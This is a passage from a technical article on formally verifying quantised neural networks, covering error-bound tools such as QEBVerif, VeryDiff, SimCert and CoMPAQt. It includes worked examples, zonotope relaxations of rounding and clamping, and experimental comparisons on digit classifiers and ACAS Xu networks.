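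For the first hidden neuron, the lower bound in the quantised network is 1.172x₁ − 0.234x₂ − 0.125, where x₁ and x₂ are the real-valued network's inputs. Subtracting 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ leaves

−0.028x₁ − 0.034x₂ − 0.125.

The smallest value of this expression over the region is −0.168, while intervals give −0.194. At the output, however, the symbolic variant gives the wider range.

| Method | Output error range | Width |
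|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate ranges | [−0.264, 0.330] | 0.594 |
| QEBVerif with intervals | [−0.245, 0.118] | 0.362 |
| QEBVerif, symbolic | [−0.197, 0.205] | 0.402 |
| All 49 inputs | [−0.152, 0.002] | 0.154 |

The second hidden neuron causes the loss because it is unstable in both networks. To bound the error from above, the symbolic variant uses the upper line for the quantised neuron and the lower line for the real-valued one. The upper line slopes while the lower line is constant at 0, so no terms cancel.

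### Deciding the remaining cases

If the error range fits within the required bound ε, QEBVerif stops. Otherwise it puts both networks into a single MILP, gives them the same input, and asks whether the error can reach ε. With r as the output difference, the program uses one Boolean to define η = max(r, 0) and requires

2η − r ≥ ε.

The left side equals |r|. If the program has no solution, the bound holds, and any solution is an input that violates it. QEBVerif can also add the difference intervals of the hidden neurons as constraints, which limit how much each pair of neurons can differ.

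This stage makes the method complete in exact arithmetic. But it relies on Gurobi, so the tolerance problems near rounding thresholds described for QVIP also apply.

### What each stage proved

Zhang and colleagues quantised networks after training to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, always with 8-bit inputs. Five were digit classifiers, the largest with 4,890 neurons including its inputs. For each they took 30 images, a radius of 3 grey levels and error bounds of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which makes 150 tasks per network and bit width. These are the first-stage results at 8 bits:

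| Hidden layers | Average width: subtraction, intervals, symbolic | Proved out of 150: subtraction, intervals, symbolic | Time per task, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.95, 0.89, 1.02 | 64, 135, 136 | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58, 5.99, 2.14 | 0, 66, 108 | 2.8 s |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42, 40.84, 3.48 | 0, 0, 86 | 4.6 s |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43, 8.99, 2.39 | 1, 50, 128 | 21 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1, 226.1, 6.20 | 0, 0, 27 | 274 s |

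The interval version proved nothing for networks with three or more hidden layers. The symbolic variant took about twice as long but still gave usable bounds. In 2026 Debbas and colleagues compared their own bounds with those from the symbolic variant.

The symbolic variant proves considerably fewer tasks when rounding is coarser. Across the first four networks, it proved 458 of 600 tasks at 8 bits, 390 at 6 bits and 173 at 4 bits. It also proves fewer tasks when the region is larger. At radius 10 and 8 bits, it proved 71 tasks for the smallest network, fewer than the 102 proved with intervals, and only 3 for the network with two layers of 512.

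The symbolic variant can do worse than plain subtraction. The other networks in the study came from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. At 4 bits and radius 3, subtraction proved 15 of 25 tasks with an average width of 0.70, while the symbolic variant proved none, with an average width of 145.7. The quantisation step is large at 4 bits, and the symbolic variant adds half a step at every hidden neuron, which the later layers magnify. At 8 bits, the symbolic variant proved 24 of the 25 tasks and subtraction proved none.

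For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues excluded the largest digit network and the largest regions for ACAS Xu, which left 2,700 tasks. The symbolic first stage settled 60.19% of them. With up to an hour per task and 24 processor threads, the MILP raised the share to 85.67%, and adding the extra difference constraints raised it to 88.59%, leaving 308 tasks undecided. These shares depend on the chosen values of ε, since a bound of 8 is much easier to prove than a bound of 1.

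In a smaller experiment with the single-layer digit network, the 8-bit version had smaller errors than the 4-bit version and was robust on more of the 90 regions tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the error bound could help developers choose a bit width, but results from one network at two widths are weak evidence for a general link between error and robustness.

### A bound for every input at once

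A simpler bound covers every possible input and every way the weights could round. In the 8-bit digit networks, the weight step is 1/128, so rounding changes a weight by at most 1/256 unless it is clamped. A neuron with 784 pixel inputs, each between 0 and 1, can then be wrong by up to 784/256, or about 3.1, in either direction. Later layers multiply this error.

QEBVerif computes much smaller bounds because it uses the sign and size of every weight error, and because each pixel can vary only slightly within the region. Positive and negative errors then largely cancel. On the single-layer digit network at 8 bits, the interval version gave the hidden neurons an average difference range of 0.043 after activation. The global bound needs one computation for all inputs, but here it is too loose to be useful.

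Zhang and colleagues also mention an earlier method that uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to bound the worst-case error of fully quantised networks. It handled only networks with one input, one output and up to four hidden layers of 10 neurons.

### From an error bound to a robustness proof

The margin test from the first section turns error bounds into a robustness proof, and QEBVerif's intervals make it slightly easier to pass. If the real-valued margin over a rival is at least m throughout the region, and the errors in the winner's and the rival's scores lie in [a₁, b₁] and [a₂, b₂], the quantised margin is at least

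m + a₁ − b₂.

If both errors lie in [−0.25, 0.12], a margin above 0.37 is enough. The original test uses only the size of each error, so it would require a margin above 0.5.

The property Zhang and colleagues tested covers only the score of the predicted class. A robustness proof also needs a bound on the score of each other class, which the first stage can compute in the same way. If the same bound held for every score, the margin between the predicted class and each other class would have to exceed twice that bound, which is 2 to 16 for the tested values of 1 to 8.

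Over a whole region, the test also adds the largest error to the smallest margin, even if they occur at different inputs. In the small example, suppose a rival scores 0.05 in both networks. The lowest real-valued score among the 49 inputs is 0.124, at (6, 5), so the smallest margin is 0.074. The largest harmful error is −0.152, at (6, 8). The sum is −0.078, so the proof fails. But the real-valued score at (6, 8) is 0.215, high enough to stay above 0.05 after the error, and the quantised score is at least 0.0625 throughout the region. The quantised network is therefore robust, but the test can't prove it, even with exact values for the margin and the error.

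Splitting the region into smaller parts can reduce this loss, because the margin and the error then vary less within each part. Using QEBVerif's MILP makes less sense if robustness is the only goal, because it contains both the whole quantised network and the real-valued one, while a tool such as QVIP solves a smaller problem.

### Same class on confident inputs

VeryDiff, the tool presented in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), checks directly whether two networks choose the same class. It represents each network's values with a zonotope, a set in which every value is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared terms between −1 and 1, and represents the difference between the networks with a third zonotope. Because the terms are shared, the tool can relate the margin and the error at the same input instead of taking the worst case of each.

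For each pair of classes A and B, VeryDiff considers the inputs that the first network puts in class A and solves a linear program that maximises the second network's score for B minus its score for A. If the maximum is never positive for any pair, the two networks agree throughout the input region. Otherwise, VeryDiff splits the region in half and tries again. The tool is sound, but it is not complete because its method of splitting does not guarantee an answer in every case.

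Tight difference bounds did not help VeryDiff prove that two networks assign the same class, and computing them slowed it down. The input region being checked may include inputs for which the first network's margin is close to zero, where even a tiny error in the wrong direction could change the class. This limits any method of bounding the difference.

Teuber and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to confident inputs. Classifiers often convert their scores into positive confidences that add up to 1, using the softmax function. For class i with score zᵢ, the confidence is

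1 / (1 + Σ e^(zⱼ − zᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. If this is at least δ, the sum is at most (1 − δ)/δ, and so is each of its terms. The margin over every rival must then be at least

t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, t is about 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 it is about 4.6. VeryDiff adds this margin as a constraint on the first network, which leaves room for a difference of up to t. The constraint also admits some inputs with confidence below δ. With ten classes and δ = 0.9, an input that leads every rival by exactly 2.2 has a confidence of only 0.5. The proof remains sound, but these extra inputs make it harder to obtain.

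VeryDiff proves that whenever the first network classifies an input in the region with a confidence of at least δ, the second network scores no other class higher than the one the first network chose. Inputs below δ have no guarantee. This restriction allows much larger regions than the usual few grey levels around one image. A later method by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen covers the whole input space.

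In tests on networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On the queries both solved, VeryDiff was a median of about 325 times faster. Some of the guarantees covered very few inputs. For three networks, both tools succeeded only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which requires a margin of about 16.

These experiments used pruned networks, which have had some of their weights or neurons removed. VeryDiff would also accept a network with rounded weights, but its difference zonotope has no term for rounding activations, so its proofs do not cover a network that runs entirely in integer arithmetic.

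### Small errors on most inputs

The guarantees so far must hold for every input in the region. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It certifies that, for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution over the region, the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most ε with probability at least γ. If the distribution is uniform, the bound holds on at least a fraction γ of the region's volume.

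SimCert first bounds the output difference above and below by two linear functions of the input, much as a worst-case method would. It then estimates how often a random input pushes either function past its limit. The standard tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each input. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance:

P(Z − E[Z] ≥ u) ≤ exp(−u² / (2σ² + 2Mu/3)).

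Here Z is the linear function, E[Z] its mean, σ² its variance and M its largest deviation from the mean. If the variance is small, large deviations are rare and the bound is tighter. The calculation assumes that the inputs vary independently.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies a probability of at least 0.139 that the difference stays within ±ε, and Bernstein's certifies at least 0.236. The linear bounds themselves imply a probability of at least 0.778, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.556. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from the probability inequalities, not from the linear bounds.

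Li and colleagues allowed 30 randomly chosen pixels to vary in tests of pruned networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The radius certified at a probability of 99.99% was 9% to 20% larger than the worst-case radius. With 5% of the network pruned, for example, the certified radius was 0.372 and the worst-case radius was 0.310, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

The remaining 0.01% matters if someone is searching for a bad input. In a region of a trillion equally likely inputs, a hundred million could violate the bound while the certificate still held, and an attacker would need only one. The certificate is better suited to random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided the noise follows the assumed distribution. Its propagation rules cover changes to weights and biases but not the rounding of activations, so the stated probability may be too high for a fully quantised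 network.

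## Zonotope bounds that treat rounding and clamping together

QEBVerif's symbolic variant relaxes rounding, ReLU and the upper clamp in turn, so the slack from each step carries into the next. Debbas and colleagues developed a single relaxation for all three. They also replaced QEBVerif's pairs of upper and lower bounds with zonotopes, which take little more computation than intervals but capture dependencies between neurons.

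### Two neurons that share noise terms

As in VeryDiff, the zonotopes represent each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. A neuron's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its noise terms' weights.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its hidden neurons compute the sum and the difference of the inputs:

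x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂

a = x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

b = x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

The ranges are [0, 2] for a and [−1, 1] for b, the same as with intervals, but the zonotope can give a tighter bound when a later neuron combines them. Adding a and b gives 1 + ε₁, because the ε₂ terms cancel, so the sum lies in [0, 2]. This range is exact, since a + b is 2x₁. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3].

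The network actually applies ReLU to both neurons before adding them. This changes nothing for a, which is never negative, but b is unstable. The standard zonotope relaxation encloses ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a noise term for the position between them. Here ReLU(b) becomes 0.5b + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃, and the output is

1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

which lies in [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2] and intervals give [0, 3]. (Athavale and colleagues print 0.5 as both the offset and the weight of ε₃. That is also sound, but it gives [0, 3], no better than intervals.)

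Zonotopes can give looser bounds than intervals for a single neuron. The relaxed ReLU(b) has the range [−0.5, 1], whereas intervals give [0, 1] because ReLU never returns a negative number.

### One strip for rounding and both clamps

Debbas and colleagues measure a neuron's values in quantisation steps. A quantised neuron with pre-activation x then outputs

f(x) = clamp(round(x), 0, C),

where C is the ceiling, the largest integer the format can hold. The lower clamp also does the work of ReLU. If x lies in [l, u], the relaxation encloses this staircase in a strip with slope λ, offset μ and error term e:

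λx + μ − e ≤ f(x) ≤ λx + μ + e.

Relaxing rounding and clamping together multiplies the neuron's existing noise weights in the zonotope by λ, changes its centre from c to λc + μ, and adds one new noise term with weight e. Relaxing them separately would add two noise terms.

The offset and error term follow from the slope. Let S be the largest value of f(x) − λx over [l, u] and I the smallest, counting the values on both sides of each jump. Then

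μ = (S + I)/2 and e = (S − I)/2.

The strip is sound because its upper edge is λx + S, and S is at least f(x) − λx by definition. The same argument applies to the lower edge. It holds for any slope, so a poor slope can make the strip loose but not unsound.

The best slope depends on where [l, u] lies relative to −1/2 and C + 1/2. Every output is 0 below −1/2 and C above C + 1/2. We write r and R for l and u rounded to the nearest integer.

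| Position of [l, u] | Slope λ | S | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entirely above C + 1/2 | 0 | C | C |
| Between them, one possible output | 0 | r | r |
| Between them, several possible outputs | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Crosses −1/2 only | R/(R − l − 1/2) | −λl | −λ/2 |
| Crosses C + 1/2 only | (C − r)/(u − r − 1/2) | C − λ(C − 1/2) | C − λu |
| Crosses both | Smaller of C/(u − 1/2) and C/(C − l − 1/2) | Larger of −λl and C − λ(C − 1/2) | Smaller of −λ/2 and C − λu |

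Debbas and colleagues count six cases because they treat the third and fourth rows as one. They prove that each slope minimises the strip's height, S − I, which equals 2e. For a range that crosses only −1/2, the height is R − λ(R − 1) for slopes up to the one in the table, and λ(1/2 − l) for larger slopes up to 1. The first expression never increases with λ and the second always increases, so the height is smallest where they meet. The strip is therefore optimal for one neuron, but this does not guarantee the tightest bound after several layers, where the error terms of many neurons add up.

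### A neuron between −2 and 3.2

Suppose l = −2, u = 3.2 and C = 15, the ceiling of a 4-bit format. The range crosses only −1/2, and R is 3, so the slope is 3/(3 + 2 − 0.5) = 2/3. This gives S = 4/3 and I = −1/3, so the offset is 0.5, the error term is 5/6 and the strip is about 1.67 high.

The staircase is flat between jumps while the strip rises, so the output could leave the strip only at one end or the other of a flat part. We only need to check the jumps and the two ends of the range.

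| x | Output just below and just above | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −1.67 to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.67 to 2.33 |
| 2.5 | 2 and 3 | 1.33 to 3 |
| 3.2 | 3 | 1.80 to 3.47 |

Every output is inside the strip. The staircase touches the upper edge at x = −2 and x = 2.5 and the lower edge at x = 0.5, so at this slope, neither edge can move inwards.

A two-step relaxation does worse. Rounding moves the value by up to 0.5, which widens the range to [−2.5, 3.7]. The ReLU relaxation for this range has a slope of 3.7/6.2 ≈ 0.60 and a height of 1.49. The rounding error adds another 0.60, for a total of about 2.09. The joint strip is 20% lower, but part of this advantage comes from the crude range. Rounding the two ends instead is also sound and gives a range of [−2, 3] and a total height of 1.8. The joint strip is only 7% lower than that.

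### Cutting the strip down with inequalities

Over the whole range, the strip allows outputs from −1.67 to 3.47, although the neuron can output only 0, 1, 2 or 3. Plain interval arithmetic would give [0, 3]. Debbas and colleagues recover these bounds with a constrained zonotope, which adds linear inequalities that the noise terms must satisfy.

If the neuron's pre-activation is 0.6 + 2.6ε₁, its relaxed output y is about 0.9 + 1.73ε₁ + 0.83ε₂. The condition y ≥ 0 then becomes

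1.73ε₁ + 0.83ε₂ ≥ −0.9,

and y ≤ 3 gives a second inequality. These rule out combinations of noise terms that correspond to impossible outputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes the same technique for ordinary networks, with two inequalities for each unstable ReLU.

To find the range of each output, the verifier now has to solve two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, instead of summing absolute weights. The collision-avoidance networks in the tests have 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so the real-valued and quantised versions together have up to 610 noise terms and 1,200 inequalities. Debbas and colleagues allow two seconds per program and fall back on the plain zonotope's bound if time runs out, which keeps the result sound.

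*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* reports that such programs become hard to solve as networks grow, and uses Lagrange multipliers instead. This method gives each inequality a non-negative multiplier and moves the weighted inequalities into the quantity being optimised. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop early and the bound will still be valid, though looser.

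The constrained relaxation also has a complete version, with up to four inequalities per neuron. Debbas and colleagues prove that this version gives the smallest convex set containing the staircase. The areas for the worked neuron are as follows.

| Relaxation | Area |
|---|---|
| Strip alone | 8.67 |
| Strip with y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 3 | 6.42 |
| Complete version | 5.10 |

In tests by Debbas and colleagues, the complete version narrowed the final bounds by less than 0.6% and took roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, so their main method uses only two inequalities. The small improvement is surprising because one of the dropped inequalities, y ≥ x − 1/2, corresponds to the side d ≥ c of the ReLU triangle, and removing it enlarges the set considerably. They suggest that the two simple inequalities capture the essential structure, but they tested this on only one input region per radius.

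### 150 runs on collision-avoidance networks

Debbas and colleagues quantised 10 of the ACAS Xu networks to 6, 8 and 10 bits and bounded the quantisation error at five radii around a single input point, for a total of 150 runs. Radii are in steps of 1/256. Width refers to the computed error range and is averaged over the outputs, networks and bit widths.

| Radius | Width: plain zonotope | Width: constrained zonotope | Width: symbolic variant | Time in ms: plain, constrained, symbolic |
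|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 1, 94, 422 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 1, 170, 485 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 3, 413, 611 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 1, 541, 641 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 3, 691, 660 |

Constrained zonotopes gave bounds about 84% narrower than the symbolic variant at radius 3, in less than a quarter of the time. From radius 13 onwards the symbolic variant was tighter, and at radius 26 it was also slightly faster. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic variant on average, and were also tighter at the two smallest radii. The run times come from two programs, one in Julia and one in Python, so they do not isolate the effect of the method.

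Averages over bit widths hide where the advantage lies. At radius 6, the widths were:

| Bits | Constrained zonotope | Symbolic variant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.1 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the average gain at this radius therefore comes from the 6-bit networks, where the half step that the symbolic variant adds at every neuron is largest. At 10 bits the half step is small, and the symbolic variant gives tighter bounds.

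Debbas and colleagues also left out two baselines, QEBVerif's interval variant and plain subtraction of the two output ranges. Zhang and colleagues had tested both on one ACAS Xu network with five input points. At 6 bits and radius 3, subtraction gave an average width of 1.43, and the symbolic variant gave 2.58. At radius 26, subtraction gave about 190 at every bit width, while the symbolic variant gave between 210 and 344. Some of the advantage at small radii may therefore come from analysing the two networks separately, rather than from zonotopes in particular, and zonotopes may not give the tightest bounds for large regions.

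One input point is very little evidence, because the widths vary greatly with the setting. At 8 bits and radius 6, the symbolic variant's average width was 0.16 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 7.6 in those by Debbas and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured only the predicted class on one network, whereas Debbas and colleagues averaged all the outputs of ten networks. The chosen point is also unusual because one of its five coordinates is −0.5, the lowest number the 8-bit input format can hold. In half of the region around the point, the format would clamp that coordinate before the quantised network received it.

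Even the narrowest average bound may be too wide for practical use. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the error on these networks stayed below values from 0.05 to 0.4. Proving a limit of 0.4 requires an error range no wider than 0.8, but the constrained zonotopes gave ranges that averaged 1.4 wide at radius 3. Individual runs may have given much narrower ranges, but Debbas and colleagues report widths, not how many such limits they could prove.

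They also compared their method only with QEBVerif's first stage, not with its MILP stage. Zonotope bounds could be used in a MILP too, but nobody has yet measured whether they would make it faster to solve than QEBVerif's bounds do. The networks they tested had only 300 hidden neurons each, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran the symbolic variant on a digit classifier with 4,096.

### Why more bits stopped helping

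At radius 19, both zonotope widths varied by less than 0.3% across the three bit widths. Most of each width must come from something other than rounding, because going from 6 to 10 bits divides the step by 16 and would otherwise have shrunk the widths a great deal.

Part of the explanation is that the strip for the neuron in the worked example has to cover the bend at zero as well as the rounding. In finer formats the same neuron covers more steps, and its strip approaches the one for an ordinary ReLU. The heights below are all in units of the 4-bit step.

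| Format | Neuron between −2 and 3.2 | Neuron that is always on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 6 bits | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| Real-valued | 1.23 | 0 |

For the neuron that is always on, rounding is the only source of error, and extra bits remove nearly all of it. For the unstable neuron, about three quarters of the 4-bit strip would remain without rounding. A larger region makes more neurons unstable and widens their ranges, so the bend at zero accounts for more of the bound.

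The error from relaxing ReLU does not cancel when the verifier subtracts one network from the other, because Debbas and colleagues give the two networks separate noise terms, even for the input. For example, two identical copies of the two-neuron network described above always have a true difference of 0, but each copy has a computed output range of [0, 2.5], so the computed range of their difference is [−2.5, 2.5].

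| Treatment of the two copies | Computed difference |
|---|---|
| Separate noise terms throughout | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| Shared input terms, separate ReLU terms | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Difference tracked layer by layer | [0, 0] |

With separate noise terms, the verifier has to allow for one network's output being at its maximum while the other's is at its minimum, as though they had received different inputs. This gives the same result as subtracting the two output ranges, even in the constrained version, since no inequality involves noise terms from both networks. The width of the error range is therefore the sum of the widths of the two output ranges. The real-valued network's range does not depend on the bit width, and the quantised network's depends on it only slightly once the bend at zero dominates. Even with perfect relaxations and no rounding error, the computed error range would be twice as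 wide as the network's output range over the region.

The subtraction results of Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern. At radius 26, the average width even rose slightly, from 186.6 at 4 bits to 190.1 at 10 bits.

Clamping could also produce an error that does not shrink with more bits. These formats cap activations at just under 4 at every bit width, while the real-valued neurons have no cap, so a large activation is cut off by about the same amount in every format. But clamping cannot explain the whole bound. The symbolic variant is also sound, so the true error range at radius 19 is at most 194.4 wide on average. At least 40% of the constrained zonotopes' width and 62% of the plain zonotopes' width is therefore overestimate.

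### Sharing the input terms

Debbas and colleagues tried giving both networks the same input noise terms. This makes the computed difference five times narrower in the two-neuron example, but it had almost no effect over the 150 runs. The average width for plain zonotopes was 361.18 with shared terms and 361.11 with separate ones.

Depth is the likely reason. Suppose a neuron's range is symmetric around zero, with radius T. The ReLU relaxation halves the existing noise terms, to a total of T/2, and adds a new term of T/4, so the input's share of the total falls by a third. After six such layers, the number in ACAS Xu, the input terms account for only (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, of the radius. Real layers can reduce this share further, because input terms reach a neuron along many paths and partly cancel, whereas each new term starts at a single neuron and has had fewer chances to cancel. Sharing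 the input terms leaves all the ReLU and rounding terms separate.

Sharing terms can also loosen the bounds. The quantised input is a rounded copy of the real-valued one, so the verifier must add a rounding term of half a step to each coordinate. At radius 3, this widens the quantised network's input region from about 3 steps to 3.5 in each direction, which loosens every later relaxation. At radius 26, the same half step hardly matters. This fits the results, in which separate terms were tighter at small radii and shared terms were marginally tighter at large ones.

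Directly tracking the difference between the two networks' values avoids the problem. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this approach with intervals, and Teuber and colleagues' tool VeryDiff uses a zonotope. If the networks are identical, their inputs, weights and biases don't differ, so the difference is still zero after a weighted sum. It also stays zero after the ReLUs, because their relaxation uses the accumulated difference. VeryDiff has no term for rounded activations, while Debbas and colleagues have a tight relaxation of rounding but analyse the networks separately. Combining the two methods looks like the obvious next step, but neither group has tested it.

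### Using the quantised zonotope directly

If the goal is to prove that the quantised network is robust, the real-valued network is unnecessary here. Suppose the analysis puts a class's score in [a, b] for the real-valued network and in [p, q] for the quantised one. With separate noise terms, the lowest possible error is p − b. Adding this to the lowest real-valued score gives

a + (p − b) = p − (b − a),

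which is below the bound p that the quantised zonotope already provides. Going through the error therefore loses the full width of the real-valued range.

The quantised zonotope can also bound the margin directly, because its output scores share noise terms that partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Debbas and colleagues report only the error of each output separately, so their results do not show how many robustness proofs this would give.

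## Guaranteeing the same class for every input

Error bounds limit how far a score can move, but often all that matters is whether the class changes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built the tool CoMPAQt to address this question directly. They call a quantised network "classification consistent" on an input if it gives that input the same class as the original floating-point network does. Their guarantee covers every input whose values lie between 0 and 1, not just a small region around one image.

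### A limit on the confidence of changed answers

Confidence here means the quantised network's top score minus its second-highest score, whereas VeryDiff used a softmax value. For each class c, CoMPAQt computes a bound d_c, the highest confidence with which the quantised network chooses c on any input where the original network chooses a different class.

Suppose the quantised network chooses c with a confidence above d_c. If the original chose another class, d_c would cover this input, so the confidence could not be above d_c. The original must therefore choose c too. The device can check whether the confidence is above d_c with one subtraction and one comparison, without running the original.

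The margin test in the first section requires the real-valued network's margin, which is not available on the device. CoMPAQt instead uses the quantised network's margin, which the device computes anyway. However, a single input whose class changes at high confidence raises the bound for the whole class, even though many inputs below the bound may keep the same class in both networks.

### A 4-bit network with two inputs

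The first section used part of this network to show that rounding can switch a neuron on. The quantisation step is 1/15. One hidden neuron computes 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.63. The other passes on x₂, and its output adds the same amount to both class scores. Class 1 therefore has the higher score if the first neuron's output is above 0.01. In the quantised version, the weights 0.9 and 0.4 become 14 and 6 steps.

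| Input | First neuron, original | Class, original | First neuron, quantised | Class, quantised | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.057 |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.045 | 1 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.057 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.09 | 1 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.123 |
| (0.69, 0.09) | 0.027 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.010 |

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the first and third inputs. (0.7, 0) changes class and (0.8, 0) does not.

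The network is small enough to work out both bounds by hand. If the original chooses class 2, the quantised neuron's pre-activation is at most about 0.078. It must reach 0.1 to round to two steps, so the neuron outputs at most one step, and the confidence in class 1 is at most d₁ = 0.067 − 0.01 = 0.057. The input (0.8, 0) has a confidence of 0.123, so it is certified. The input (0.75, 0) is consistent, but its confidence only equals d₁, so the device has to treat it like (0.7, 0).

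Class 2 is worse, because no input in it can be certified. The quantised network always assigns this class with a confidence of exactly 0.01, and the last row shows that the classification is sometimes wrong, so the bound d₂ is also 0.01.

### Both networks in one program

CoMPAQt encodes the original and quantised networks in a single MILP with the same input. It then maximises the quantised network's confidence in class c, subject to the constraint that the original does not score c above every other class. To be cautious, it counts a tie in the original as a change of class.

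An exact encoding of a b-bit quantised ReLU would need b + 2 Booleans, b for the steps and two for the clamps at zero and at the ceiling. A network with 100 hidden neurons at 8 bits would need 1,000. The exact encodings described earlier were practical because they only covered a few grey levels around one image, but here every neuron can take its full range of values. CoMPAQt keeps the two Booleans for the clamps and drops the ones for the steps. Between the clamps, the output may lie anywhere within half a step of the pre-activation, so the allowed points form a parallelogram around the staircase. In the example, a pre-activation of 0.05 gives exactly one output, 0.067, in the real network, but the program allows any output from 0.017 to 0.083.

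If a neuron's pre-activation can't exceed the ceiling, the second Boolean is unnecessary. If it can exceed the ceiling slightly, CoMPAQt may replace the top of the parallelogram and the flat part above it with a trapezoid, which also saves that Boolean. Let C be the ceiling, s the step and u the largest possible pre-activation. The trapezoid's lower side runs from 0 at s/2 up to C at u, so where the pre-activation equals C it is too low by

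C − C(C − s/2)/(u − s/2).

CoMPAQt uses the trapezoid if this loss is below 0.1. With a step of 1/15 and a ceiling of 1, the loss is 0.05 for a neuron with u = 1.05 and 0.17 for one with u = 1.2, so only the first gets a trapezoid.

The program also contains constraints that relate each quantised neuron to its counterpart in the original network. CoMPAQt bounds the difference between the two by passing intervals through both networks, much as QEBVerif does. It then solves two small MILPs per neuron, each limited to 10 seconds, to try to tighten these bounds. In the example, the first quantised neuron can exceed the original one by at most 0.11. This bound alone shows that d₁ is at most 0.11, which is twice the true value but low enough to certify (0.8, 0).

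For a credit-default network at 16 bits, the program without these constraints or the relaxations had reached a bound of 5.54 when it hit the time limit. Adding the constraints lowered the bound to 0.23. Adding the parallelogram and trapezoid relaxations then cut the time from 1.46 hours to 0.46 without changing the bound.

A relaxation adds solutions that the real networks cannot produce, so it cannot lower the maximum. Stopping the search early is also safe, because Gurobi keeps an upper limit on the maximum throughout, and CoMPAQt can use that limit as the bound. If the bound is too high, CoMPAQt still certifies only consistent inputs, but it certifies fewer of them and sends the rest to a slower correction step.

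Two of the printed constraints break this rule. They keep a neuron's output within the limits computed for its pre-activation, but rounding can carry the output past those limits. For example, if the pre-activation is at most 2.6 steps, the output can round up to 3 steps, but the constraint caps it at 2.6. The trapezoid has a similar fault when u is above the ceiling by less than half a step. Leaving out real behaviour could make d_c too low, so an inconsistent input could pass the check. Widening the limits by half a step would repair the first fault, and using the parallelogram would repair the second. The computed limits are often wider than the true range, which may hide the problem.

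### Correcting the uncertified inputs

The first correction method runs more precise versions of the network until one's confidence exceeds its bound. Suppose the bounds for class c are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network outputs c with a confidence of 2. The answer is uncertified because 2 is below 10. Since 2 is also below 5, the method predicts that the 12-bit network would fail too and goes straight to 16 bits. If the confidence there is above 1, it returns that class, and otherwise it runs the original network. A bad prediction adds running time but cannot produce a wrong class, because each answer has to pass the check for the network that produced it.

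The second method is for devices that can't hold the more precise versions. It trains several networks for the same task from different random starting points, quantises them all to the same low precision and tries them in turn until one is confident enough. If none is, it returns the first network's class with a warning.

The ensemble's certificate does not always guarantee the class chosen by the user's original network. When the second quantised network passes its check, its class is guaranteed to match only that of its own floating-point original, which is a different network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state as a theorem that any input on which the ensemble is inconsistent is also one on which the original network's quantised version is inconsistent. This fails if consistency means agreement with the original network, because the first quantised network may choose the original network's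 class with too little confidence, and the second may then confidently return another.

### How many inputs the bounds certify

The networks were small. The fully connected ones had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the convolutional ones had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Two of the three datasets were tables of personal data, with 14 inputs for predicting income and 23 for predicting credit default, and the third was the MNIST digits. Computing each bound was limited to 1.5 hours on 32 processor cores. Many runs reached that limit, and the average was between 1.1 and 1.4 hours at each precision. For one of the digit networks, computing the bounds for ten classes at three precisions one after another would take about 25 hours.

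The table shows how often the rounded networks agreed with the original on test inputs and how often the bound could certify that agreement. The last two columns show how much the first correction method reduces multiplication work. These savings follow from the published figures for that work and depend on whether the method starts at 8 or 12 bits.

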